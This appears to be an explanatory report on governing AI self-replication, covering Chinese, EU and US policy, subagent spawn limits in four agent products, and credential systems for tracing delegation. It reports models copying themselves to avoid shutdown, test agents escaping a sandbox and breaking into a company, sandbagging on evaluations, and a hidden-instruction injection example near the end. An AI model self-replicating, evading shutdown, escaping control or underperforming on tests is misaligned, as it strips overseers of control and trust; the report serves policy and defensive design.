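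The framework is guidance, not law. In a state television interview that Chen (2026) edited as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng described it as a yardstick regulators can use to measure companies. Companies may therefore find it unwise to ignore. Stricter rules may follow. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for AI agent safety. A Chinese policy issued in May 2026 already calls for users to keep the final say over agents' decisions. That could cover a decision to spawn, though the newspaper's account doesn't mention copying.

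The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists self-replication as a possible source of loss of control, and the ability to self-replicate as a capability developers should consider when they look for serious risks. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Under the code, a developer whose model can replicate has to assess the danger and keep it acceptable, but doesn't need anyone's permission before the model makes a copy.

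### The American kill switch bill

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would have the Department of Homeland Security require large AI companies to maintain the ability to stop their models from running, cut off users and shut the models down, but it does not mention copying or replication. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. After a serious incident, the department could order a company to take these steps, and a company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. The bill covers models that used more than $100 million of computing power in development, earn the company at least $500 million a year and are offered to others as a service.

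The bill comes closest to addressing replication in its definition of a loss-of-control scenario, in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. One example is a model that gains access to its own weights without authorisation. A model whose weights are secret would have to do this before it could copy them elsewhere, so the bill in effect treats the step before copying as an emergency. An agent that starts a thousand subagents on its provider's servers needs no such access, and would count as a loss-of-control scenario only if something else went wrong.

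Copying is part of the case for the bill. In the announcement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, points to controlled tests in which models tried to copy themselves onto outside servers to avoid shutdown. But a shutdown power is least useful against this kind of copying, because it reaches only the company's own servers.

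The bill also excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to OpenAI's test agents, which escaped their sandbox in July and broke into the company Hugging Face. A court could reasonably decide either way on whether the exclusion covers that incident. The agents were in a test, but the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and they had left theirs. Congress would do well to settle the point in the text.

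The bill is hard to apply to open-weight models. A company that publishes weights but offers no service falls outside the definition of a covered entity, as does anyone who runs a model only for personal or academic use. The department would have to consider how developers release their weights when it updates the definitions, so it might extend the definitions. But a developer cannot shut down a model that other people run on their own computers.

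In August, Rep. Ted Lieu was still urging Congress to pass the bill, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). No law in force anywhere appears to require human approval before an AI copies itself.

### Whether a bright line would help

A bright line is a rule that leaves little to judgement. It is useful mainly because people can tell when somebody has crossed it. A company under commercial pressure can more easily persuade itself that a risk is acceptable than that a forbidden copy doesn't exist. The Beijing wording is not yet clear enough to be a bright line, but redrafting could fix that.

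Copying is also easier to observe than most of the other items on the Beijing list. Deciding whether an AI has increased its power "unduly" requires a judgment about how much power is appropriate, whereas copying an AI means moving a large file to a machine and running it there. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, and a provider can watch for a transfer of that size leaving its network. This works less well for open-weight models, because people legitimately download their files all the time.

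A ban on the act of self-copying is generally easier to verify than a ban on the ability, but inspectors would catch a copy only once it exists. Banning the ability would prevent copies, but inspectors would have to rely on tests to verify that a model lacks it, and the model may not cooperate. Version 3.0 of the Chinese framework cites reports of models that recognised an evaluation and deliberately performed worse.

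The third argument for the rule is that rival states could agree on it. The Global Call's organisers describe red lines as the lowest common denominator among governments, and point to treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons that hostile powers negotiated during or soon after the Cold War. The chemical weapons treaty has a verification body that oversaw the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles. But the biological weapons treaty, which Jacobstein cited as a failure, seems the closer parallel, because copies of an AI model are easy to hide.

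Chinese and American views of the danger overlap. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo that collects statements favourable to cooperation, quotes President Xi Jinping's call in July 2026 to ensure that AI is "always under human control". Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, told reporters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ over how to frame and rank them. Agreeing that self-replication is dangerous does not mean agreeing to forbid it, however, and neither government has proposed the Beijing rule as law.

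The most practical objection is that ordinary products would break the rule. Coding agents routinely start subagents on their own model, and on the broad reading each of those is a copy. Companies would respond by asking users to tick a box, which users would do without reading, and explicit approval would soon mean very little. A narrower rule could avoid this by forbidding an AI to run its weights, or a successor of similar ability, on any machine that neither its developer nor an authorised operator controls. Spawn limits would then govern subagents on a provider's servers. The narrower rule is less simple than the original, but it covers the case that first frightened people, and a company could obey it without withdrawing a product.

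The rule is harder to apply to models with published weights. If it forbids the ability to self-replicate, the two models in the Fudan test violated it in 2024, and nobody can recall them. Safety training doesn't solve this, because anyone who downloads a model can undo the training. TC260 acknowledges in version 3.0 that users of open-source models may remove or bypass the safeguards and that developers cannot repair every copy at once.

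Defenders of the rule can answer that it should apply to new models, which developers would test before publishing. But any model good at running computers will probably be able to copy a file and start a program, so this would come close to a ban on publishing capable models. Chinese developers have built much of their strategy on open weights, which they promote partly because security teams can inspect and modify them. The strict version of the rule would therefore restrict Chinese developers far more than American companies that keep their weights secret, which makes agreement between the two countries less likely.

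## What agent software now lets an agent spawn

No government requires an agent to get permission before it spawns, but developers of agent software already set their own limits. These limits differ considerably across four programs. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and Claude Code is Anthropic's. OpenClaw and ZeroClaw are general assistants that people install on their own machines and connect to a model. In all four, the harness starts the subagents and enforces the limits, so the count of subagents doesn't depend on the agent's own notes. The developers change the settings every few months, and sometimes within days, so each value needs a date.

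### The default limits

OpenAI's *Subagents*, as of 17 June 2026, lists default limits of six open agent threads and one level of nesting for Codex. A thread is one agent's running conversation. By 3 September, OpenAI had renamed the setting for open threads and no longer stated its default or listed a depth setting. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, as of 23 November, allows three layers below the main conversation and 20 running subagents per session. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, as of 25 October, lists defaults of five levels, five active children per agent and eight running children per parent. ZeroClaw Labs' *Delegation & SubAgents*, as of 11 June, describes a fixed limit of one level.

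| Program and date | Levels below the first agent | Children per agent | Running at once | Largest population, with the first agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, 17 June 2026 | 1 | No separate limit | 6 threads | 7 |
| Codex, 3 September 2026 | None listed | None listed | Codex picks the number | Unknown |
| Claude Code, 23 November 2026 | 3 | No separate limit | 20 subagents per session | 21 |
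| OpenClaw, 25 October 2026 | 5 | 5 active | 8 per parent | 3,906 |
| ZeroClaw, 11 June 2026, parallel calls off | 1 | No stated limit | 1 child | 2 |
| ZeroClaw, 11 June 2026, parallel calls on | 1 | No stated limit | No stated limit | No fixed number |

The Codex total assumes that the main thread doesn't count toward the limit of six. OpenAI's September version excludes it, and the June version probably did too.

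Claude Code allows at most 20 subagents to run at once. Its depth limit doesn't restrict how many subagents each agent can spawn, and Anthropic sets no limit on how many a session can create in total. If 20 were always running and each took three minutes, a session would get through 400 in an hour.

A session can have more than 21 agents. Claude can resume a finished subagent without the harness checking the cap, and the cap doesn't apply in sessions that use a setting called ultracode. When all 20 subagent places are full, a user can still start a fork, which is a subagent that inherits the whole conversation so far. The cap also covers only one session, so somebody with five sessions open could have 105 agents.

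With five children per agent and five levels, the branching formula gives OpenClaw a total of 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,906 agents, if a parent waiting for its children still counts as active. OpenClaw applies its limit of eight running children to each parent separately, so the limit has no effect at the default settings, where an agent may have only five. A limit of eight across the whole tree would restrict the total far more. OpenClaw's earlier default was a depth of one, which allowed six agents. The highest permitted settings are five levels and 20 children. If the owner also raised the limit on running children to match, the formula would give 3,368,421 agents. The owner would run out of computing capacity or money long before that, so these settings don't really cap the population.

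ZeroClaw's parent waits while its child works, which is why the total is two. If the owner turns on parallel tool calls, one parent can run several children at once, and ZeroClaw Labs gives no maximum. The limit is then a budget of actions per hour and spending per day that the parent and its children share.

ZeroClaw has a second tool, delegate, which hands a task to a different agent that the owner has already configured. It is off by default. Once the owner permits it, tasks can pass down three levels by default and go to several agents in parallel. The one-level cap therefore applies when an agent starts another run of itself, but not when it delegates to other agents.

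### How the defaults have moved

Claude Code's subagents could not spawn subagents of their own until June 2026, when Anthropic (2026) introduced nesting and capped chains at five levels "to prevent runaway concurrent trees". The depth cap could not prevent such trees without a breadth limit.

Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.215* (2026), a third-party summary of the release of 19 July, reports that Anthropic instructed Claude not to spawn agents unless the user asked for them or named a type of agent. A request to be "thorough" was no longer enough. Two days later, Anthropic added the cap of 20 and switched nesting off by default. According to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates* (2026), the cap stops a single message from starting an unlimited number of background agents. Anthropic may have added these limits because the instruction had not reduced spawning enough, or it may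 have needed two more days to finish them.

The default nesting limit went from five levels to one and then, by November, to three. These changes took less than six months, which suggests that nobody yet knows how much nesting is useful. Anthropic also had to fix how depth was counted, because in some releases foreground subagents could nest without limit and subagents that Claude resumed lost their original depth.

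Codex began with no default cap on threads. The code change *feat: cap number of agents (#9855)* set a default of 12, and by June it was six. *Add configurable agent spawn depth (#12251)* let users choose the spawn depth, which had been fixed in the code.

OpenAI has also loosened the rule about who decides to spawn subagents. In June, it wrote that Codex "only spawns subagents when you explicitly ask it to", which is close to the explicit human approval that the Beijing scientists wanted for copying. By September, an instruction in a project's files could also trigger spawning. Such an instruction is a standing approval, and the user may not have written or read it. At the Ultra setting, ChatGPT could delegate without any request if parallel work would clearly improve speed or quality.

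Claude Code currently works in a similar way. Claude delegates when a task matches the description of an available subagent, and it can start forks on its own unless the user turns them off. So by autumn, the two largest products both let the model decide whether to spawn agents in at least some settings, within a numerical limit.

### What happens at the limit

A harness can withhold the spawning tool from an agent that has reached the limit, or leave the tool available and refuse the request. Claude Code withholds it from subagents at the lowest permitted level, so they do the work themselves and return a summary. OpenClaw does the same. Withholding the tool is a tidy solution because the agent has no refused request to retry.

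Forks are an exception in Claude Code. They keep exactly the same list of tools as their parent, which lets them reuse text the model has already processed and makes them cheaper to run. A fork at the limit therefore still has the spawning tool, but gets an error if it calls it.

ZeroClaw leaves the tool in the child's list and returns a message that a subagent "may not spawn its own subagents (depth-1 cap)". If the owner never allowed the parent to spawn, a different message names the agent concerned. These messages help an owner see why a task failed and let the model plan around the refusal. OpenAI's two versions don't specify what Codex returns when it refuses to spawn. They do specify that an action needing a person's approval fails if no one is there to give it, and that the parent receives the error.

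The cap on running agents needs different handling because a slot may open a minute later. When 20 subagents are running, Claude Code returns "Concurrent subagent limit reached" with an instruction not to retry. Without that instruction, a model might repeat the request until it succeeded, adding to the cost with each attempt. Claude instead does the job itself or asks the user to raise the limit, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.217* (2026).

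Asking the user for a higher limit makes sense when the user has a large job and the budget for it. But the cap is then no longer fixed, and the argument for raising it comes from the agent requesting the increase. A user who has just watched a long task stall will probably agree to raise it.

### Who can change the number

In Claude Code, the limits are two environment variables, which are values a program reads when it starts. Users can set them in a settings file, and the cap on running agents can be any positive whole number. Administrators can also deny the spawning tool, which stops delegation to subagents, or block particular types of subagent.

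Codex reads its spawn limit from a configuration file, which can belong to the user or the project. In OpenClaw, the owner sets the spawn depth and number of children within fixed ranges. Changing the depth limit also affects existing agents, so raising it immediately lets agents at the old limit spawn.

ZeroClaw caps its own subagents at one level below the first agent and has no setting to change that depth. ZeroClaw Labs describes the cap as "a hard refusal at the tool, not a budget". The owner can let an agent spawn by including the spawning tool among those its risk profile permits, which works as a replication permission given in advance. An agent that ZeroClaw's scheduler starts counts as a first agent, so it may also spawn one level of subagents.

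A hard cap is safer when the user is in a hurry, but it makes agents less useful, since some tasks need a subagent to spawn its own subagents. Anthropic gives the example of a reviewer that sends out a separate checker for each fault it finds. Under ZeroClaw's rule, the reviewer would have to check every fault itself or leave that work to its parent.

Like any limit in a harness, these don't apply to an escaped copy. Someone running an open-weight model in OpenClaw would start with its default limits, but could raise them or edit the program's public source code.

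### What a child inherits

A child agent in ZeroClaw inherits almost everything from its parent, including its security policy, model, access to memory and identity in the database. The harness removes the child's tool for switching models. Parent and children share one action budget, which prevents the doubling that Zhu and Wang warned about. If a parent may take 100 actions an hour and starts four children, the five agents can take 100 actions an hour between them.

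ZeroClaw Labs has also written a strict check for attenuation. The harness would reject a child's policy that granted any privilege the parent lacks, such as access to another folder or a higher spending limit, and would report the offending item. At present, however, both parts of the program that create subagents request an identical copy of the parent's policy, so no child yet has fewer privileges than its parent.

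Codex subagents inherit the user's current sandbox and approval settings, including `--yolo`, which turns off both. Users can define a type of subagent that only reads files, which would be a sensible choice for most research tasks.

Claude Code doesn't follow attenuation strictly. A subagent normally works under the same permission mode as the main conversation, but its definition can let it edit files without approval even when the main conversation requires approval for each edit. The definition can also connect the subagent to an outside service that the main conversation cannot use. This is useful because the main conversation then doesn't have to include tools that only the subagent uses. A subagent can use the most dangerous mode, which skips permission prompts, only if the main conversation is already in it.

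In Claude Code, permissions can also pass from a subagent to the main agent. When a background subagent needs approval, the user sees a prompt with the subagent's name on it. If the user grants permission for the rest of the session, it applies to every agent in the session, even if the user meant to trust only that subagent. Agents cannot grant each other such permission, because Anthropic doesn't count a message from any agent as the user's approval. The payment protocol AESP similarly bars parent agents from approving a child's requests.

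OpenClaw has different rules for a child agent's tools, credentials and memory. The child keeps a snapshot of the tool rules that applied to whoever made the request, though stricter general restrictions still apply. Credentials are less restricted. Each agent can have its own, but every agent can also fall back on a shared set, and no setting prevents this. A child with very few tools may therefore still have credentials for several services.

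OpenClaw uses a lineage record to control access to private memory. The host records each child's parent, the exact session that created it and whether the owner started the chain. The agent cannot supply these facts itself. When the child requests memory, the host checks every step back to the root and refuses if somebody has reset one of the parents. The owner then has to start a new child from a current session. These products rarely use lineage records to decide anything, but here the check prevents a child started from a group chat from reading the owner's private notes just because it descends from another agent.

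### Why the makers limit spawning

Most of the reasons for these limits concern cost and predictability. OpenAI warns that deeper nesting can turn a broad instruction into repeated rounds of spawning, which use more tokens (the units of text that models process and companies bill for), take longer and put more load on the user's computer. It adds that a cap on open threads doesn't remove "the cost and predictability risks" of deep recursion. OpenClaw limits children per agent to prevent "runaway fan-out from a single orchestrator" (an agent that manages others). OpenClaw's *Sub-agents* also lists making the tools hard to misuse as an aim.

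Some agent software also tracks the agents it spawns. Claude Code displays subagents as a tree with a count of each one's descendants, and keeps each subagent's transcript for 30 days by default. OpenClaw records a child agent's role at creation so that people can trace it. A stop order sent to an OpenClaw orchestrator also goes to all its descendants, which is possible only because the program keeps track of them.

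ZeroClaw's records are weaker. A child shares its parent's identity, so the main sign that it ran is a new session number in the log under the parent's name. ZeroClaw Labs calls this "a thin signal" and plans to add a clear record. An investigator would have to match session numbers to learn whether the parent or the child deleted a file, and memory that the child saved appears as the parent's.

None of these companies presents a spawn limit as protection against an agent that tries to do harm. That seems right, because the number of agents is a poor measure of danger. Twenty subagents that can only read files are less worrying than one that can send money. A limit of six threads keeps costs down and would slow an agent attempting large-scale harm, but each subagent's permissions matter more.

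The makers don't want fewer agents in general. OpenAI's June version includes an experimental tool that takes a spreadsheet and starts one subagent for every row. A file with 600 rows produces 600 agents, running six at a time, and the job would take 50 hours if every agent used its full half-hour allowance. ZeroClaw normally ignores a second identical tool call in the same turn, but it allows repeated spawn calls because an owner may want to compare several agents' answers to the same task.

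Customers buy such features for their ability to spawn agents. The cap on running agents still applies, but the total number spawned depends on the size of the user's file. A cap on that total per session would catch mistakes such as feeding in the wrong spreadsheet, and users could raise it when they intended to spawn more. None of the four makers documents such a cap.

### Whether agents hold back by themselves

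Product limits would be less necessary if agents started only as many copies as a task needed. The Fudan test could not show whether agents do this, because the researchers told the models to replicate. In two later experiments, researchers gave agents ordinary work and observed whether they chose to copy themselves.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes a test in which agents managed services on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines with software that starts and stops programs across them. The instructions never mentioned copying, so an agent had to notice that demand was high or resources were short, decide to replicate, and do so with the cluster's real tools. The tasks were achievable, so that an impossible goal would not distort the result.

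*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (September 2025) takes the same approach with more than 20 agents. The researchers modeled the tasks and working environments on those in industry, varied the goals and operating conditions, and checked each agent's progress against a series of milestones. They combined several measures into one risk score and concluded that "significant self-replication risks are prevalent" when agents work under realistic pressure.

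This answers part of the objection to the Fudan test, but it doesn't show that the agents wanted to spread. Engineers routinely start more copies of an overloaded service, and cloud companies sell software that does so automatically. An agent that adds a copy when demand doubles may be doing its job well. The report on the Kubernetes test calls the agent's decision "autonomous intent", a strong term for what could be ordinary maintenance.

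The number of surplus copies is better evidence of an agent's restraint than the total number. If one copy can handle 100 requests a second and 450 are arriving, five copies are enough. An agent that starts five has behaved correctly, one that starts twelve has created seven too many, and one that starts none has failed at its task. Counting every copy as a danger would rank the agent that started none as the safest. A single risk score also doesn't tell an operator choosing a cap how many extra copies agents tend to make and under what conditions.

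Still, the experiment is a reason not to rely on the agent's restraint alone. An operator could tell an agent to add copies only when necessary, but the agent would then judge both whether there is a need and how to respond. The cluster can enforce a maximum whatever the agent decides. The copies run on the operator's machines, so the operator can refuse them, and a cap slightly above the highest expected demand would have almost no downside.

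All the agents in *Dive into the Agent Matrix* predate October 2025, and the models in current products are far more capable. Newer models may follow instructions more closely and make fewer surplus copies. But they are also better at operating servers, so those that do overreact might create more copies before anyone noticed. We can't tell from the 2025 results which effect is larger.

The idea of agents that multiply under load has reached people outside the field. In February 2026 the Ukrainian news site inshe.tv reported on an article by Oleksii Kostenko, who heads a laboratory on technology and law at Ukraine's National Academy of Legal Sciences. He described such experiments and worried about AI in banking apps, government portals and energy systems. He said the danger is "uncontrolled self-scaling", not an evil robot.

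Kostenko proposes a clear limit on how many copies may exist at once, rather than a ban. He also proposes independent tests of models under stress, with public results, and would require the AI to explain why the service needs another copy. The limit is easy to build, as the four products show. The explanation is less useful, because a model that has misjudged the need for another copy will give that mistaken judgement as its reason. It would help most if the operator's software checked it against something the model doesn't control, such as the number of requests arriving.

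## How identity systems record that one agent created another

A harness that starts a subagent can record which agent asked for it, as OpenClaw's does. But subagents often use outside services, such as a bank or a code repository, which can't read the harness's records and have to rely on what the subagent shows them.

An agent presents a credential, which can establish which software is calling, on whose behalf, with which permissions and until when. Few credentials establish all four, and a password, for example, establishes only that the caller knows the password.

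Suppose Maria authorises an assistant to pay her household bills, up to £500 this week. The assistant starts a child agent to handle the utilities, and the child starts a grandchild to pay the electricity company £80. The grandchild contacts Maria's bank. The kind of credential the agents use determines how much the bank can learn about all three.

### What the bank sees

The easiest arrangement is to share a credential. Maria gives the assistant her banking password, or an API key (a secret string that a program sends with each request), and the assistant passes it to the agents it creates. The bank then sees only Maria and can't tell that any agent is involved. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards agency, warns that people already commonly share their own credentials with agents, which makes it hard to hold anyone accountable.

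The *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, compares impersonation to telling a friend your secret code for a night club. The club can't tell which of you came in, and you can't bar your friend without changing your own code. In delegation, by contrast, the owner can revoke each permission separately and trace its use to whoever received it.

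OAuth, the standard that lets one website use your account on another without learning your password, supports delegation. An authorisation server that the bank trusts issues a token, which is a signed statement of what an application may do. An extension called RFC 8693 lets a program exchange one token for another that names it as the current actor. The grandchild's token could contain this:

```
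"sub": "maria",
"act": { "sub": "grandchild",
         "act": { "sub": "child",
                  "act": { "sub": "assistant" } } }
```

The bank can see that the grandchild is acting for Maria, and that the child and the assistant acted before it. The server's signature shows that nobody has altered the list since. But the earlier agents signed nothing, so the bank is relying on the server to have recorded them correctly. Under RFC 8693, the bank also ignores those agents when it decides whether to allow the payment. Addepalli (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chain for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, objects that earlier actors are "informational only" and that the bank gets no cryptographic proof of the path.

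A more basic limitation is that the token records who acted for whom, not who created whom. If the child had passed the job to an existing payment agent, the token would look the same. If the assistant's maker registered all three agents as one application, the same name could appear three times, and RFC 8693 doesn't specify whether the server should keep the duplicates.

Workload identity is better at establishing which software is calling. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, SPIFFE, as a framework for giving cryptographic identities to workloads, or running programs. Software called SPIRE checks facts about a program and the machine it runs on, then issues the program a short-lived certificate. The bank would see a name like `spiffe://assistant.example/payments`.

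That is good evidence of which company runs the caller, if the bank trusts the company's SPIRE server. But the certificate doesn't normally mention Maria or the other two agents, and twenty identical payment agents would usually share one name. SPIRE's records have a field called "parent", but it identifies the machine, not the agent that started the program.

Capability tokens start from a different question. Instead of asking who the caller is, the bank asks for proof that the request is authorised. In macaroons, a format that Google researchers published in 2014, a holder can narrow a token without contacting the issuer. The bank keeps a secret key K and computes a code from it with a keyed hash H, a function that is easy to compute with the key and infeasible to reverse:

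s₀ = H(K, "grant 7")

Each restriction c added to the token produces a new code from the previous one:

sᵢ = H(sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)

The bank adds "at most £500" and gives the result to the assistant. The assistant adds "utilities only" for the child, and the child adds "£80 to the electricity company, today" for the grandchild. The grandchild receives the list of restrictions but only the last code, s₃. To remove the £80 limit, it would need s₂, which it cannot work out from s₃. The bank checks s₃ by recomputing every step from K.

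Biscuit, a later format, uses digital signatures instead of keyed hashes, so any service can check a Biscuit with the issuer's public key, without needing a secret like the K required to check a macaroon.

Both formats enforce attenuation very well, so the bank can be certain that the grandchild's permission is a narrowed version of the grant it gave the assistant. But it can't tell who added the restrictions. The assistant could have added them all itself, or passed its token to ten children unchanged. The only record of which agent created which is whatever names somebody chose to write in the token, and neither format verifies them. Narrowing also doesn't stop ten children from together spending more than the grant, as Zhu and Wang warned, unless the bank keeps a running total.

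### Capping depth and revoking a parent

| Credential | Is descent verified? | Can the credential cap depth? | Does revoking the assistant stop the grandchild? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared key | No record of it | No | Only if Maria changes the key for everyone |
| OAuth token exchange | Asserted by the server | Yes, if the server refuses further exchanges | Only if the server cancels later tokens too |
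| SPIFFE | No record of it | No | No |
| Macaroon or Biscuit | For permissions, not agents | Partly, by limiting added restrictions | Yes, if the bank checks a list of revoked tokens |

Bucci and colleagues think that systems shouldn't try to forbid further delegation. An agent that can't get a token for its child can share its own token or make the calls on the child's behalf. Either way, the bank's records show only the parent. Forbidding delegation therefore makes the records less complete without reducing the number of agents.

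This is a good argument against relying on the credential to cap depth, but a weaker one against a cap in the harness, because if the harness doesn't start the child, the parent has no child to share its token with. Bucci and colleagues accept that very restrictive environments can prevent sharing, and a well-built sandbox may be one. They also describe an experimental system that warned employees when a delegation broke company policy and let them justify it. This may work for people, but an agent could probably produce a justification for every child it tried to create.

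Revocation mostly depends on tokens expiring. Suppose each OAuth token lasts an hour, and the assistant gets one at noon. The child exchanges it at 12:59 for a token that lasts until 13:59, and the grandchild exchanges that one at 13:58. The grandchild can then keep paying bills until 14:58, almost two hours after the assistant's own token expired. The server could prevent this by giving each new token the same expiry time as the one exchanged for it, but RFC 8693 doesn't require this. The nanotechnology guidelines also didn't specify whether a copy must keep the original's termination date.

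A child agent's capability token keeps any time limit its parent received, because the child cannot remove it. Biscuit also gives each added block an identifier, so the bank can refuse one block and everything derived from it. If Maria discovers that the assistant is misbehaving but nobody tells the bank which identifier to refuse, the grandchild's token still works until it expires.

### Microsoft's agent identities

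Microsoft's Entra Agent ID adds accounts for agents to Entra, the directory in which many companies keep their employees' accounts. An administrator starts from a blueprint, a template for one kind of agent. Microsoft allows a blueprint only to create and remove agent identities in a company's directory. A service needs the blueprint's credentials and a special permission to create an identity, so the system includes a kind of replication permission, given in advance. But this permission covers only the creation of accounts, and an agent can start a child agent without requesting an account for it.

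Microsoft gives the example of a "Sales Assistant Agent" that several teams deploy, with a separate identity for each deployment. An administrator can revoke a permission from all of these identities at once, or disable them all. Each identity can also have a sponsor, the person or group accountable for the agent, which is close to what a lineage record needs at its root.

The directory records less about agents created by other agents. Microsoft's list of the parts of an agent identity includes a blueprint and a sponsor but no parent agent. If the North American sales agent starts two child agents, they can share its identity, in which case the directory has one entry for all three. Alternatively, a service can create two more identities from the same blueprint, and the directory then shows the children at the same level as their parent. Either way, the directory records only one level of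 descent, from blueprint to identity, however many generations of agents there were.

Microsoft explains that disabling one agent identity doesn't affect the others. Disabling a parent therefore wouldn't stop a child with its own account. Disabling the blueprint would stop the child from signing in, but it would also block every uninvolved sales agent in the company. A company-wide policy can also block agents from getting tokens, but it doesn't prevent anyone from creating new agent identities.

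The activity logs for Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach Microsoft's services, don't separate agents from other callers. Microsoft advises combining these logs with the sign-in logs to find out which callers were agents.

When an agent acts for a signed-in user, Microsoft's token lists the user as the subject and the agent as the actor. An agent identity can get tokens only within the company that created it, so this arrangement wouldn't by itself help Maria's bank, which is outside that company.

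### Work on the standards

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, is the main venue for fixing the weak chain in RFC 8693. Addepalli's draft of February 2026 proposed a tamper-evident, ordered record of every actor. The April version, which the IETF (2026) hosts as a work in progress, replaced that record with six optional formats that keep the existing meaning of OAuth's fields. The June version, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), has contributors from Oracle, JPMorgan Chase, Telefónica and Aryaka. Some of its formats are "declared" and others "verified", and they differ in how much of the chain they disclose.

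*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses a gap in existing standards, which have no consistent way to represent a delegated actor across different types of token or to indicate what type of entity the actor is. For example, a bank can read that "grandchild" acted for Maria without knowing whether "grandchild" is an AI agent or an ordinary program.

None of these drafts is a standard yet. Anyone may submit a draft to the IETF, and drafts expire after six months unless their authors renew them. Even a fully verified chain would show only that somebody holding each agent's key took part, so one agent with three keys could sign as three agents. Cryptography can prevent people from altering a record later, but it can't ensure that the record is complete. An agent could start a child that never appears in the chain because the child never exchanges a token.

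The OpenID Foundation maintains a widely used standard for signing in, and published a white paper on agents in 2025. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) draws on the white paper to say that agents need their own identities and shouldn't impersonate users, and that OAuth suits fixed workflows better than chains of agents that delegate to one another. The foundation also wrote AuthZEN, a standard way for a service to query a separate policy system about whether to allow a request. With AuthZEN, Maria's bank could check the grandchild's current authority on each request instead of relying on a token issued an hour earlier.

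NIST is further from a finished product. In February 2026, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence asked for comments on a project to apply existing identity standards to agents, and received more than 600 responses. On 27 October it published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the ten tenets would make every agent traceable to whoever launched it. Agents would also have temporary, revocable access and a log they can't alter. The launcher could be a parent agent as well as a person, in which case the tenets would come close to requiring lineage records.

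NIST concedes that current standards don't yet meet every tenet. NCCoE is still collecting comments to inform a draft project description, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.) The project will eventually produce a practice guide with worked examples. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidance on protecting tokens from theft and misuse, which is of more immediate help because a chain of actors is of little use if outsiders can steal the token that contains it.

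The February paper excludes agents from untrusted outside sources. That is a reasonable starting point for a project on company systems, but it omits escaped copies. Maria's case is also difficult because, as NIST acknowledges in its August post, businesses have little control over the identity of a consumer's agent and may struggle to tell it from a person, especially if the consumer shared a password.

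### Research proposals

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes adding a delegation token to the OAuth and OpenID standards. One token identifies the user and another identifies the agent. The user signs the delegation token, which links the two and states what the agent may do. A bank could then verify that a customer had authorised a particular assistant, which it can't do with a password. The proposal has the large practical advantage of working with sign-in systems that companies already have. Ibrahim and Li object that it still treats delegation as issuing and checking tokens, and doesn't deal with chains in which agents delegate to further agents.

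*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) focuses more on information than on permissions. It proposes giving an ID to each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, so that people dealing with the instance can look up facts about it. A user could check its safety certifications, and an investigator could find out whom to contact to shut it down. Instances are close to what a spawn limit needs to count, because three running agents would have three IDs even if they used the same weights. But the company running the system would assign the IDs, so the count would depend on the accuracy of that company's records.

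Ibrahim and Li's framework replaces the chain inside a token with a live map of who has delegated to whom. Before an agent opens a document, the software that controls access to it checks the map. It allows the request only if three conditions hold: a human has permission to open the document, an unbroken chain of valid delegations leads from that human to the agent, and the agent has an active session in the part of the organisation where the document belongs. Ibrahim and Li prove that, under their stated assumptions, no agent gets access unless all three conditions hold.

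Revocation is clearest in this approach. Removing Maria's delegation to the assistant from the map also removes that path to the grandchild, so the grandchild's next access check fails unless another valid path leads to it. Expiry times work the same way, because the software evaluates them at each request.

The framework also defines depth-bounded delegation with a limit K. If K is 0, the agent can't delegate further, and if K is 1, it can do so once. Ibrahim and Li show how to build this for small values of K but leave it out of their core model. The limit applies only to delegations, so it wouldn't detect a child agent that never receives authority of its own.

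The proof guarantees that each agent stays within the permissions of the human at the root, but not within those of its parent. For example, a child whose session covers the whole company could open a folder that its parent, confined to one department, could not. Ibrahim and Li say that the ordering of permissions from wider to narrower depends on the domain, and they leave it to whoever writes the policy. A company that wants strict attenuation therefore has to add that rule itself.

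Speed doesn't seem to be an obstacle. Ibrahim and Li compared permission checks with and without the agent layer in 13 synthetic organisations, modelled on Google Drive and Slack, with up to 1,200 users and nearly 800,000 recorded relationships. The median check took less than 7 milliseconds in every case, although the agent layer roughly doubled the average in the largest organisations because a few checks were much slower. Few users would notice, since an AI model usually takes seconds to decide on an action. However, the delegation chains had at most two steps after the first agent, and all the tests ran on one laptop-class processor.

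The framework depends on every request going through the checking software. Ibrahim and Li give the example of a document containing a hidden instruction to publish some code. The agent that reads it may be fooled, but it has permission only to read documents, so the attempt fails. If the agent also had a stray password for the code repository, and the repository didn't check requests against the map, the attempt would succeed.

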